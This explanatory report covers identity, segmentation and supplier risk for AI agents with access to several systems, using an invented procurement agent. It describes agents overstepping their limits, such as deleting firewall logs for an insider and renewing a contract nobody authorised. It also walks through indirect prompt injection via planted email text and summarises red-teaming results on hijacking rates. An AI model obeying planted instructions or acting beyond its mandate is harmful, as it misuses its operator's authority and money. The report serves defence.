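# How AI agents with access to several systems change identity, segmentation and supplier risk

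## What is an AI agent with access to several systems?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. A tool is a function or service that the agent can call, such as one that sends email or queries a database. Much office work involves several programs, as when someone reads a message, looks up a record, changes a figure somewhere else and tells a colleague. An agent needs access to all of those programs to do the same work. Combined access means one agent's access to several systems at the same time, including the paths it opens between them. For example, an agent that can read a mailbox and enter payments connects those two systems, even if nobody built a connection between them.

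The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose publications many organisations use as a security baseline, is working out how agents should identify themselves to other systems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the concept paper for that project, defines agents in much the same way. It doesn't cover models that answer only from their training data or that only look up documents before answering. NIST's newer pages call AI agents "SI agents" because an executive order of September 2026 has federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of AI, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026).

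Much of an agent is ordinary software. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes agents as hybrids of conventional programs and one or more large language models, the text-producing models behind chatbots. An agent also has a memory of earlier work and a set of tools. Retrieval tools collect information, while execution tools change something by writing a file, sending a message or running a command. A system administrator would describe this as the difference between read access and write access.

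### The procurement agent

The rest of this report uses the invented example of a company that runs a procurement agent to handle purchases and correspondence with suppliers. The agent reads from five systems and writes to four of them.

| System | What the agent reads | What the agent writes |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier mailbox | Invoices, quotes, questions from suppliers | Replies |
| Contract repository | Prices, terms, end dates | Amendments and renewals |
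| Finance system | Orders, budgets, past payments | Payment entries and approvals |
| Staff directory | Who works where, who approves what | Nothing |
| Team chat | Messages among the buyers | Messages |

This company is based on a scenario in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) of the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the scenario, an organisation wants to reduce friction, so it gives an agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and reviews the permissions only once, at deployment. The agencies' scenario does not include the staff directory or the team chat.

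By letting an agent approve payments, this company goes against both parts of the agencies' advice, which is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad access. The temptation is understandable, though, and NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes early agent deployments in general as putting features and immediate value ahead of security.

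### One run, step by step

Suppose a buyer types: check this morning's invoice from the paper supplier, and enter it for payment if it agrees with the contract.

The program that runs the agent sends the model this sentence, the developers' standing instructions, and a list of the available tools with a short description of each. The model breaks the job into steps and writes its first request, which is to search the supplier mailbox for today's messages from this sender. The request is only text, and the model cannot open a mailbox itself, so the program reads the request and runs the search.

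The mail server accepts only authorized calls, so the program includes an access token, a digital credential, usually time-limited, that shows what its holder may do. The server then checks which principal is calling (authentication) and whether that principal may do what it requests (authorization). A principal is any person, program or agent that a system can identify and grant permissions to. These checks don't establish why the agent wants the message. They may not even establish that the agent made the call because, as NIST points out, anyone who obtains a plain "bearer" token or an API key can use it. An API key is a fixed code that programs use much like a password.

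If the token passes, the server returns the invoice email, and the program adds the email's text to the model's input. The model then chooses the next step based on the developers' instructions, the buyer's request and the supplier's words together. It looks up the contract and finds the agreed price, searches the directory for the person who approves stationery, enters the payment in the finance system, messages the approver in the team chat and reports back to the buyer. Booth and colleagues point out that the agent may fetch tools and resources for the model many times in this loop before the run ends. Each result can change what happens next. The buyer's one-sentence request mentioned an invoice and a contract, but the agent used five systems, each of which required a credential.

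Each of those systems accepts requests in its own way, so without a shared standard somebody has to write a separate connector for each. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers a system's tools in a form any compatible agent can use. The agent fetches the list of tools from the server, and the model chooses among them based on their descriptions. MCP relies on older standards for identity. Booth and colleagues name OAuth, which sets out how services generate, protect and deliver authorization tokens, and OpenID Connect, which deals with authentication. The tokens determine how much the agent can do through a connection. Because MCP makes connecting easy, adding a sixth system to the procurement agent would probably take an afternoon, which is one reason to expect combined access to grow.

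### Why an agent is neither a script nor an employee

Before agents existed, a company might have automated its invoices with a script that fetched new ones each night, compared each total with the purchase order and queued mismatches for a clerk. A programmer fixed those steps in advance, so a reviewer could read the code and list every system the script would touch. An agent can decide its workflow from the task and from whatever it reads along the way, which Kim and colleagues see as one of the main differences from traditional software. They treat this flexibility as a matter of degree. If a developer fixes the order of the steps and leaves the model only the content of each, the agent stays fairly close to a script. The six agencies warn that a highly flexible agent may respond to the same prompt with different actions on different runs. A successful test therefore gives less assurance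 about the next run than it would for a script.

An agent with access to five systems poses different risks from a purchasing clerk with the same access, although both choose their own steps. NIST expects agents to far surpass people in speed and scale, and to try several paths to a goal, some of them through tools or data that nobody meant them to use. A clerk who finds the finance system locked will most likely ask someone. Even without technical controls, she is restrained by knowing that it is wrong to approve her cousin's invoice and that she can lose her job. She also knows that a letter from a supplier is not an order from her manager, even when it is phrased as one. Language models are much less dependable at making this distinction.

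### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. For example, a supplier's email might end with a request, in small grey type, to close any reply with a rhyme about envelopes. The procurement agent's reply then ends with such a rhyme, though nobody at the company asked for one. The mail server accepts a valid token and sends a message the agent is allowed to send, with no leaked password or software crash. This works because the model receives the supplier's text in the same stream as the buyer's request and the developers' instructions, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which parts are instructions to follow.

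Kim and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker leaves text where the agent will find it instead of dealing with the agent directly. In direct prompt injection, the attacker controls part of what a user gives the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that developers filter inputs and rank some instructions above others, but they claim only that such input controls "partially mitigate" the common risks. The rhyme was harmless, but if the hidden line had concerned a payment, the agent would have become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority can use.

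### What the five practices take for granted

Organisations already have controls for who can reach which system and how to respond when something goes wrong, and the six agencies want them to manage agents within those controls. Five practices matter most for an agent with combined access. Each was developed for people and conventional programs and still relies on an assumption from that time.

**Identity and access management** is the practice of giving every principal an account, verifying its identity and deciding what it may do. A principal can be a person or a program, and practitioners call the accounts and credentials of programs non-human identities. NIST describes the core of the practice as accountability, which a system achieves by verifying both the identity and the permissions of whoever attempts a transaction. The governing rule is least privilege, which means that a principal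 gets only the access its task needs. Somebody therefore has to know in advance what the task needs. That is easy for a script, which does what its programmer wrote, and manageable for a clerk, who does roughly what her contract describes. Booth and colleagues asked the public, as an open question, how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment. Accountability also assumes that the account in the record belongs to whoever acted. Biometric Update reports that agents often work under shared or borrowed credentials, in which case nobody can tell what acted or on whose behalf.

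**Segmentation** divides a network or a set of systems into parts with controlled connections, so that a compromise of one part does not spread to the others. Older designs concentrated on defending the perimeter. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) explains that once attackers had breached it, nothing hindered them from moving between the systems inside. Segments limit this movement. For example, traffic from the mail servers to the payment servers has to cross a checkpoint that admits only certain kinds of connection. This works as long as the connections are few and deliberate, and as long as a compromise spreads over the network, where a checkpoint can stop it.

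Zero trust extends this idea by having the system evaluate each request on its merits, wherever in the network it comes from. A policy decision point allows or denies the request, and can consider the time, the location and the condition of the device. An enforcement point then carries out the decision. NIST compares the space behind a checkpoint to an airport boarding area, where everyone who has passed security is trusted. Zero trust shrinks that space by moving the checkpoints as close as possible to each resource. NIST expects most organisations to run a mixture of perimeter-based and zero trust security for now, and has since worked with 24 collaborators on example set-ups for *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*. However, zero trust evaluates requests individually, which suits settings where a valid request from a verified principal usually has an acceptable purpose.

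**Monitoring** means recording logins, file reads, payments and other events, and searching the records for signs of trouble. Software alerts a person when activity matches a known attack pattern or departs from what an account normally does. A clerk's account that opens forty contracts at three in the morning stands out because clerks don't normally work then. Monitoring depends on misuse looking different from normal use, but an agent can work at any hour and its ordinary behaviour varies from run to run. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the attacker's actions also produce records that look legitimate because a trusted agent carried them out.

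When monitoring finds a problem, a company follows its **incident response** plan to contain the damage, restore the systems and tell those who need to know. NIST's Special Publication 800-61 is a standard American reference. NIST, the NSA and CISA drew partly on it for ten voluntary practices they issued in October 2026 for developers who train and evaluate agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* (2026). The three agencies needed a new definition of an incident. In a conventional incident a system or its information is the target, whereas an agent that takes significant uninstructed actions against its operator's controls is the source, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). Conventional plans are written for an intruder whom the defenders can lock out, and they don't usually cover whether the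 company's own software will keep to its task once the intruder has gone.

**Supplier risk management**, also called third-party risk management, covers the outside companies, software components and services an organisation depends on. A company typically vets a supplier before signing, keeps an inventory of the components it runs, and reviews them at renewal or after a scare. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend that organisations using agents verify every outside component before adding it, maintain a registry of these components, and restrict the agent to an approved list of tools and versions. These checks work if the company knows its suppliers before using them and if components keep behaving as they did when approved. Those conditions may not hold, because the agencies note that some tools and agents load new software packages while they run.

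## Why is combined access riskier than each permission alone?

Companies usually grant permissions one at a time. At the company with the procurement agent, one person gave the agent access to the supplier mailbox so it could answer questions about deliveries, and another gave it access to the contract repository so it could check prices. Both decisions are easy to defend, but together they let the agent answer one supplier's email with another supplier's prices, which nobody had decided to allow. Other pairs of permissions have similar effects.

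| The agent reads | The agent writes | Why the company allowed each | What the two allow together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract repository | Supplier mailbox | To check prices; to answer suppliers | A supplier learns what its rival charges |
| Team chat | Supplier mailbox | To follow the buyers' discussions; to answer suppliers | A seller learns the most that the buyers would pay |
| Staff directory | Supplier mailbox | To find the right approver; to answer suppliers | A stranger learns who approves payments |
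| Supplier mailbox | Finance system | To read invoices; to enter payments | Text from outside the company determines a payment |

Access checks don't catch the risk of combined access because each system checks only its own requests. The contract repository checks who may read contracts and the mail server checks who may send mail, and an agent with both permissions passes both checks.

### The confused deputy

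Security engineers met this problem in ordinary software long before AI agents existed. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true" story from about 1977, when he worked with the computers of Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared machines. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a computer can execute, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. It stored them in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to that directory.

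The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write in that directory, found that it could, and let it overwrite the billing file.

It's hard to say which permission was the mistake. Customers need to choose where their output goes, and the compiler needs to save its statistics. Hardy pointed out that the code for debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when the compiler received its licence. The compiler then had authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that licensed it, but it couldn't specify to the operating system which authority it was using when it opened a file.

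Tymshare added a way for the compiler to declare whose authority it was using, so a request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two kinds of authority, and each new exception complicated the rules for opening files. The last version Hardy wrote down had fourteen "ands" and "ors". He came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and permit their holder to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for his output file, but he can't give it one for the billing file because he doesn't have one. Tokens that limit an agent to one task rest on a similar idea.

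An agent is a more general case of the confused deputy. The problem in Tymshare's compiler came from a file name, and a programmer could have listed every place where the compiler wrote a file. An agent reads whole documents, and any sentence in them may influence any of its tool calls. Tymshare's repair is also hard to apply to an agent. The model would have to declare that it was entering a payment on the buyer's authority and not the supplier's, but it can't reliably keep track of which of them asked for the payment.

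An attack doesn't always require hidden text. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that has broad write access to a company's file system so that it can install security patches. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow the deletion no matter who asks.

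### Counting the paths

The number of such combinations is easy to work out. Let R be the set of systems that an agent can read, and W the set of systems that it can write to. A direct path exists wherever the agent can read something in one system and act on it in a different one. There are |R|·|W| ways to choose one system to read and one to write to. In |R∩W| of these the two are the same system, so the number of direct paths is

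|R|·|W| − |R∩W|

The procurement agent can read five systems and write to four of them, so it has 5·4 − 4 = 16 direct paths from one system to another. Processing the paper supplier's invoice needed about four of these: from the mailbox and the contract repository to the finance system, and from the staff directory and the finance system to the team chat. The other twelve or so were also open during that run.

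The number of paths grows faster than the number of permissions. If the company connects a sixth system that the agent can both read and write to, the number of paths rises by nine, to 6·5 − 5 = 25. Whoever approves the connection will probably look at what the sixth system contains, and may never consider the nine new paths.

The obvious remedy is to divide the work. Suppose the company replaces its one agent with three, each of which reads one system and writes to one other:

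- One agent reads the supplier mailbox and posts summaries in the team chat.
- One agent reads the contract repository and enters orders in the finance system.
- One agent reads the staff directory and tells the team chat who is on duty.

These three agents have three direct paths in total, none from the mailbox to the finance system. But if the agents can send each other messages, whatever one reads can influence what another writes. Together they read three systems and write to two others, which makes 3·2 = 6 paths and reopens the one from the mailbox to the finance system. The same thing happens without messages if one agent writes to a system that another reads. The six agencies warn that if one agent fully trusts another, a compromise of the trusted agent can affect both. In their procurement scenario, other agents gradually begin to rely on what the procurement agent produces.

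The number of paths is only a rough guide to risk, because it doesn't reflect how sensitive the data is. The path from the staff directory to the team chat counts the same as the path from the contract repository to the supplier mailbox, although the first carries information any colleague can look up and the second could lose the company a negotiation. The count also doesn't reflect how likely misuse is, which depends largely on who can put text where the agent will read it. Anyone can write to the supplier mailbox, but only a few employees can edit the directory. Kim and colleagues treat the trustworthiness of an agent's inputs and the sensitivity of its data as separate dimensions of its design, alongside its tools and its freedom to choose its own steps. They argue that defences for single components can't deal with the risks that come from combining them.

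OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, suggests assessing more than reach, including the harm still possible with controls in place and the "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing an agent can finish before a person or another system must make an independent decision. If a buyer has to approve every payment, all sixteen paths still exist, but the agent can no longer send money by itself. OpenAI notes that requiring approval for outgoing messages does less to protect confidentiality, because the agent has already read the data and may have another permitted way to disclose it.

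Many companies seem to have lost track of what their agents can reach. In late May and early June 2026, 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, 71% of respondents said their agents could reach sensitive information. At about four in ten organisations, agents reached data they weren't approved to access, and across the survey they accessed roughly twice as much data as anyone had approved. Forty percent of the developers surveyed gave agents access that stayed active after the task ended.

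1Password sells tools for managing passwords and other credentials, and is building a product that ties each credential to an agent and the person who authorised it. A finding that access is out of control is therefore good for its business. The figures also come from what people said about their employers. One respondent described the audit trails for non-human accounts at his company as "basically nonexistent", and people at such a company can only guess what its agents have touched. The survey is decent evidence that the problem is common, but I wouldn't put much weight on the factor of two.

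### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Few companies will assess sixteen paths, or twenty-five, whenever somebody wants to connect a new tool. Two rules of thumb from 2025 reduce the job to three conditions. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposed the better-known one. Simon Willison is a software developer who also coined the term "prompt injection". He warns that an attacker can steal data through any agent that combines the following:

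- **Access to private data.** The procurement agent can read contracts, budgets and the buyers' chat.
- **Exposure to untrusted content.** It reads emails from anyone who writes to the supplier mailbox.
- **A way to communicate externally.** It sends replies. Willison interprets this condition broadly, so that a tool which only loads an image from the web, or offers the user a link to click, also meets it.

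The theft requires all three conditions. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker can't reach the model, and without external communication the agent can't send the data out. A single tool can meet all three conditions. For example, a mailbox can contain private correspondence, receive messages from strangers and let the agent reply.

Researchers reported such a case in 2025 involving GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. GitHub's official MCP server let an agent read public text, open private repositories and publish proposed changes, so an outsider could get an agent to disclose the contents of private repositories. Willison lists this among more than a dozen similar findings in products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others. He says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route by which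 the data got out. This fix removes one of the three conditions but leaves the model just as easy to mislead. It also depends on a vendor who controls the whole product. When users connect tools from different sources, as MCP encourages, no vendor can close the route, and Willison advises them to avoid combining the three conditions altogether.

The trifecta covers only data theft. If an email leads the procurement agent to approve an invoice at twice the contract price, the company loses money even though no private information has leaked. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison acknowledged this gap and welcomed a broader rule that Meta had published two days earlier.

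Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) states that, until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **[A]** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **[B]** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **[C]** It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, such as a payment, a file or a calendar entry, which is the main addition to the trifecta. If a task needs all three properties and can't continue in a new session with a fresh context, the agent should not act autonomously. It needs at least supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

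The procurement agent has all three, so the company has to remove or limit one. It could remove A by letting the agent read mail only from trusted senders, but new suppliers would then get no answer, and attackers sometimes take over a trusted account. Removing B would cut the agent off from contracts and payments, leaving it little to do. The most practical choice is probably to limit C by having a buyer approve each payment and reply. Meta makes the same choice for a hypothetical travel assistant, which has to ask for confirmation before it books or pays. An agent can also change its configuration during a session. For example, it might search the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens any internal system.

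Willison liked the Rule of Two but soon objected that untrusted input (A) and the ability to change state (C) can be harmful together even without private data. For example, if an agent reads comments from the public and updates the opening hours on a shop's website, a stranger's comment could lead it to announce that the shop has closed for good. The rule permits this pair on the grounds that an agent without access to anything sensitive can't do serious damage. Willison admitted that adding an exception would spoil the rule's simplicity.

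Another kind of harm involves no attacker. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, so every component permits the payment. But a renewal is a contract, and nobody asked the agent to sign contracts. If the agent read only trusted internal records, it would comply with the Rule of Two and could still commit the company to another year. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. It says the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design that follows it can still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

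### How often hijacking succeeds

Both rules assume that untrusted text can take control of an agent. How often this happens depends heavily on the attacker's effort, and the early tests involved very little. Most replayed a fixed list of attack texts written for other models.

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US agency NIST published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests it ran with help from the UK AI Security Institute. The team used AgentDojo, a public test environment in which an agent performs office tasks and comes across planted instructions. The agent ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the more resistant models of the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. The team then developed new attacks for this model on one set of tasks and tried them on tasks they had held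 back, where the strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, messaging and banking environments that they were not designed for.

Repeating the attacks also raised their average success rate on five selected malicious tasks, from 57% with a single attempt to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. This matters for the procurement agent because an attacker can easily send a second email.

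The model tested in these results is now outdated, but the lesson about adaptive attackers has held up. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks that could adapt to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, according to Willison's summary, and a group of human attackers got past all twelve.

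Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reported on a much larger exercise, a public competition held by the AI security company Gray Swan. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Across 41 scenarios, agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. Participants could plant text in one place that an attacker could plausibly control, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then gave the user a final answer with no sign of it. About 3% of all attempts (8,648) succeeded. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

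The 81% and 0.5% success rates measure different things, so they don't show that the risk fell in a little over a year. The 81% is for the best attack that a professional team could find, whereas the 0.5% covers every attempt that anybody made, including clumsy ones, and most attempts also had to conceal the result. Successes kept rising in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, which suggests that the participants weren't running out of ideas. Unlike a stranger writing to a real company, though, they could see the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their figures as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. They didn't study attackers who adapt over several exchanges.

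A company choosing a model may find the differences between models more useful than the absolute rates. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model fell to at least one attack, and that more capable models were not consistently more robust. Attacks that worked on a robust model were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the reverse.

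Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times since, most recently in August 2026 (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). By autumn the human attackers were having much less success. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that attacks from the competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Kurakin and his colleagues work at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, and they asked whether this meant somebody had solved the problem.

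They concluded that nobody had. They built 100 scenarios, each with a user's task and an unrelated action for the attacker to bring about. Groups of AI agents, rather than people, searched together for a working attack and shared notes on their progress. The strongest attackers could reliably get models to follow planted instructions, including models that had looked robust in the public competition. Every model tested resisted less as the attacking agents became more capable. Three recent open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Deepseek-4.1-Flash, resisted very little despite their high scores on ordinary benchmarks.

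A company's own results might be better than this test's for two reasons. The researchers switched off Gemini's usual protections, so they tested the model rather than the product. They also chose harmless actions as the attacker's goals, such as logging somebody's vital signs during a conversation about tutoring, so the results don't reflect a model's ability to refuse obviously dangerous requests. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions to test whether models can tell whose instructions to follow, rather than whether they recognise a crime. They also note that an attacker can combine steps that each look harmless into a harmful result. An agent with access to several systems gives an attacker many such steps.

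Tests can't establish how often any of this happens at work. In the 1Password survey, 47% of developers said an agent had taken an unintended action after following instructions in a webpage, document, email or tool output. The figure is high, but it doesn't distinguish attacks from accidents, such as an agent obeying an old "please forward to accounts" at the bottom of an email.

### Can anyone prevent prompt injection altogether?

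The best-known argument that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, compares the problem with an older one. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form that expects, say, a surname, and a badly written website runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database treats whatever the attacker types as a surname.

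A language model has no equivalent of that separation. Developers can train a model to prioritise some passages or mark others as data, but David C regards these measures as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that only predicts which text comes next. He concludes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully preventable. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", unlike Hardy's compiler, which was a confused deputy that engineers could repair. Organisations should therefore reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

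There is a strong case that training can't guarantee protection, but it can still help. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst result in the first competition, and newer Gemini models now resist almost all of the attacks that came out of it. Many attackers will give up at that point. But security engineers tend to be unimpressed by percentages, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. Willison says that stopping 95% of attacks would earn a failing grade in web security.

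People who build defences argue instead that a company can protect itself without making the model impossible to fool. OpenAI advises companies to assume that everything an agent retrieves is untrustworthy, and to enforce limits that still hold when the agent is mistaken or manipulated. A planted instruction may then change what the agent attempts without changing what it can complete. David C recommends much the same, and points to designs from Google and ETH Zurich that restrict what a misled model can do. Willison, who had complained for two and a half years about the lack of progress, called the Google DeepMind design the first exception.

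*AutoDojo* (2026) provides some experimental support for this approach. It tested ten defences against attacks that adapt. The defences reworded the prompt, filtered the text or controlled the surrounding system. Five of the ten had almost completely stopped a fixed attack on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attack got through four of those five. Some of the defences that controlled the surrounding system continued to protect the agent. GPT-4o-mini is a small and rather old model, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents, but a limit that a separate program enforces should depend much less on which model the agent uses.

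Such limits take away some of the convenience for which the company wanted an agent. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The paper supplier has no right to enter payments in the company's finance system, so under this rule the procurement agent could read the supplier's invoice, but from then on somebody or something else would have to enter the payment.

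## Whose identity should an agent act under?

The finance system can give the procurement agent fewer privileges than the buyer only if it can tell the two apart, which depends on whose account the agent uses. Suppose the agent approves an invoice from the paper supplier at twice the contract price, and an accountant finds the payment a week later. What she can learn and do about it depends on which of four account arrangements the company uses.

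| The agent acts under | What the finance system's log shows | What the company can revoke | Who answers for the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer's own login | The buyer approved the payment | The buyer's login, which locks her out too | The buyer, whether or not she knew |
| A shared service account | "Purchasing-automation" approved it | The account, which stops every program that uses it | Whoever looks after the account, if anybody does |
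| A distinct agent identity | The procurement agent approved it | That agent's access alone | The agent's owner, if the company recorded one |
| A distinct identity bound to a named person or system | The procurement agent approved it for the buyer | The agent's access, or only the authority this buyer gave it | The buyer for what she asked, the owner for how the agent did it |

An agent that uses the buyer's login impersonates her, because other systems can't tell the two apart. In delegation, the agent acts under its own identity with authority the buyer has given it. The last column describes responsibility inside the company. The legal position is less clear. In *AI Identity*, a review of standards and regulation, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents.

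### Borrowed identities

Sharing a login with an agent is often the quickest way to get it working, and NIST reports that people now commonly do this with both personal and company credentials. NIST calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts". One reason is that sharing undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who made a transaction so that they can't credibly deny it later. This matters most for things like payments and health records. A buyer who shares her login with an agent can't prove that she didn't approve a double payment. A dishonest buyer could also approve a friend's invoice by hand and blame the agent.

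An agent can impersonate a user even when it has its own account. MCP lets an agent pause and ask the user for more information, a feature called elicitation. The agent could ask a buyer which of two delivery addresses to use, but it could also ask for the buyer's password and log in as them. NIST points out that the MCP specification warns against using elicitation for sensitive information.

A shared service account keeps the buyer's name out of the log, but it doesn't identify the agent either. If the agent shares an account with the old invoice script and a reporting tool, the log shows the accountant only that one of the three programs approved the payment. Disabling the account stops all three, so someone will probably want to wait until the end of the month to do it.

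Many organisations seem to run agents under shared service accounts or human users' identities. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Its *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* reports that 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for agents, 31% let agents work under human users' identities, and 68% couldn't clearly distinguish what agents did from what people did. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the sample is small and Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

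### Why a stolen key proves nothing

Giving the agent its own account doesn't help much if a thief can easily use that account too. The finance system checks an API key by looking it up in its records. It checks that a bearer token is genuine, hasn't expired and permits the request. A stolen copy of either passes these checks because it is identical to the original.

NIST considers API keys especially risky because they give broad access to a service, whereas a token can carry some limits. People also leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. Agents make this old problem worse because they read many files. NIST warns that an agent may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access than anyone intended.

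The traditional remedy is rotation, replacing credentials on a schedule so that stolen copies stop working. Few organisations do this thoroughly, according to the *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) from the SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation. SANS surveyed more than 500 security professionals, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* reports, and 85% of them were in the United States. Only 8% of organisations rotated more than three quarters of their non-human credentials every 90 days, while 59% rotated fewer than half and 15% didn't know.

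SANS says the other 92% fail to rotate most of these credentials, which is too harsh. The 92% includes people who didn't know and, if the answers add up to 100%, about 18% who rotated between half and three quarters. The survey also covers every kind of non-human identity, so it doesn't show how often companies rotate agents' credentials in particular. The *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) states that sponsors paid for the research but had no role in its design, data collection or analysis.

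ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports that teams often fear that changing a machine's credentials will break a service account and cause downtime, which helps explain their reluctance to rotate them. Even with rotation every 90 days, a key stolen on a random day will work for another 45 days on average. A credential that expires after an hour works for an hour at most, but nobody can replace credentials by hand that often, so software has to issue them.

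### How an agent gets an identity of its own

NIST wants organisations to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and to bind these to the person or system that operates it. For the procurement agent, this would start with a registry entry that records what the agent is for, which systems it uses and who owns it. The owner has to explain the double payment, so the company must name a new owner if she leaves. The NSA's guidance recommends blocking any identity or key that isn't in the registry, according to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a blog post from the software vendor Permit.io.

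The agent then needs a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key produces signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them but not produce them. If an administrator copied a private key onto the agent's machine by hand, the company would have another long-lived secret to lose. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) avoids this by giving programs short-lived identities while they run. The SPIRE software implements it.

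Otsuka and colleagues describe how SPIRE decides whether to issue an identity. When the procurement agent requests one, a small SPIRE program on the same machine inspects the agent's process, including the account it runs under, the cloud machine it runs on and the digest of its container image. A container image is the packaged software from which the agent starts, and a digest is a fingerprint calculated from its contents, so altered software has a different digest. If these details match the ones the company registered, SPIRE issues a certificate or a signed token in the agent's name. This check, called attestation, prevents another program on the same machine from getting the agent's identity just by requesting it.

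The agent can use its certificate to connect to the finance system through mutual TLS. TLS protects web traffic, and normally only the website proves its identity. In mutual TLS both sides do, without a shared password. This covers only one connection, so if the request goes through a gateway, the gateway can identify the agent but the finance system can identify only the gateway.

A proof-of-possession token carries the agent's identity past the gateway and also solves the problem with bearer tokens. It works only with a private key that the agent holds, and the agent must sign each request. In a design that Otsuka and colleagues describe, the signature covers the request's type and address, the time, and a number used only once. A thief who copies the token can't use it without the private key, and can't approve a payment with a signature made for reading an invoice. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession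 (DPoP) applies the same idea to OAuth tokens, and NIST says it can reduce the danger in many cases of token theft.

So far the finance system knows which agent is calling, but not that the agent is working for the buyer. To show that it is, the agent presents its own credential and the buyer's token to an authorization server, which issues a new token that names the buyer in one field and the agent in another. The finance system can then check and record both. The OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, calls this an on-behalf-of flow. If the agent runs overnight without a buyer, the company could bind the agent's identity to the scheduling system that started it.

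Older systems may accept only a password or an API key. The company can keep that credential in a vault, a separate program that calls the system for the agent. The agent holds only a reference to the credential, so it can't leak the credential itself, and the company can cut off the agent's access by cancelling the reference.

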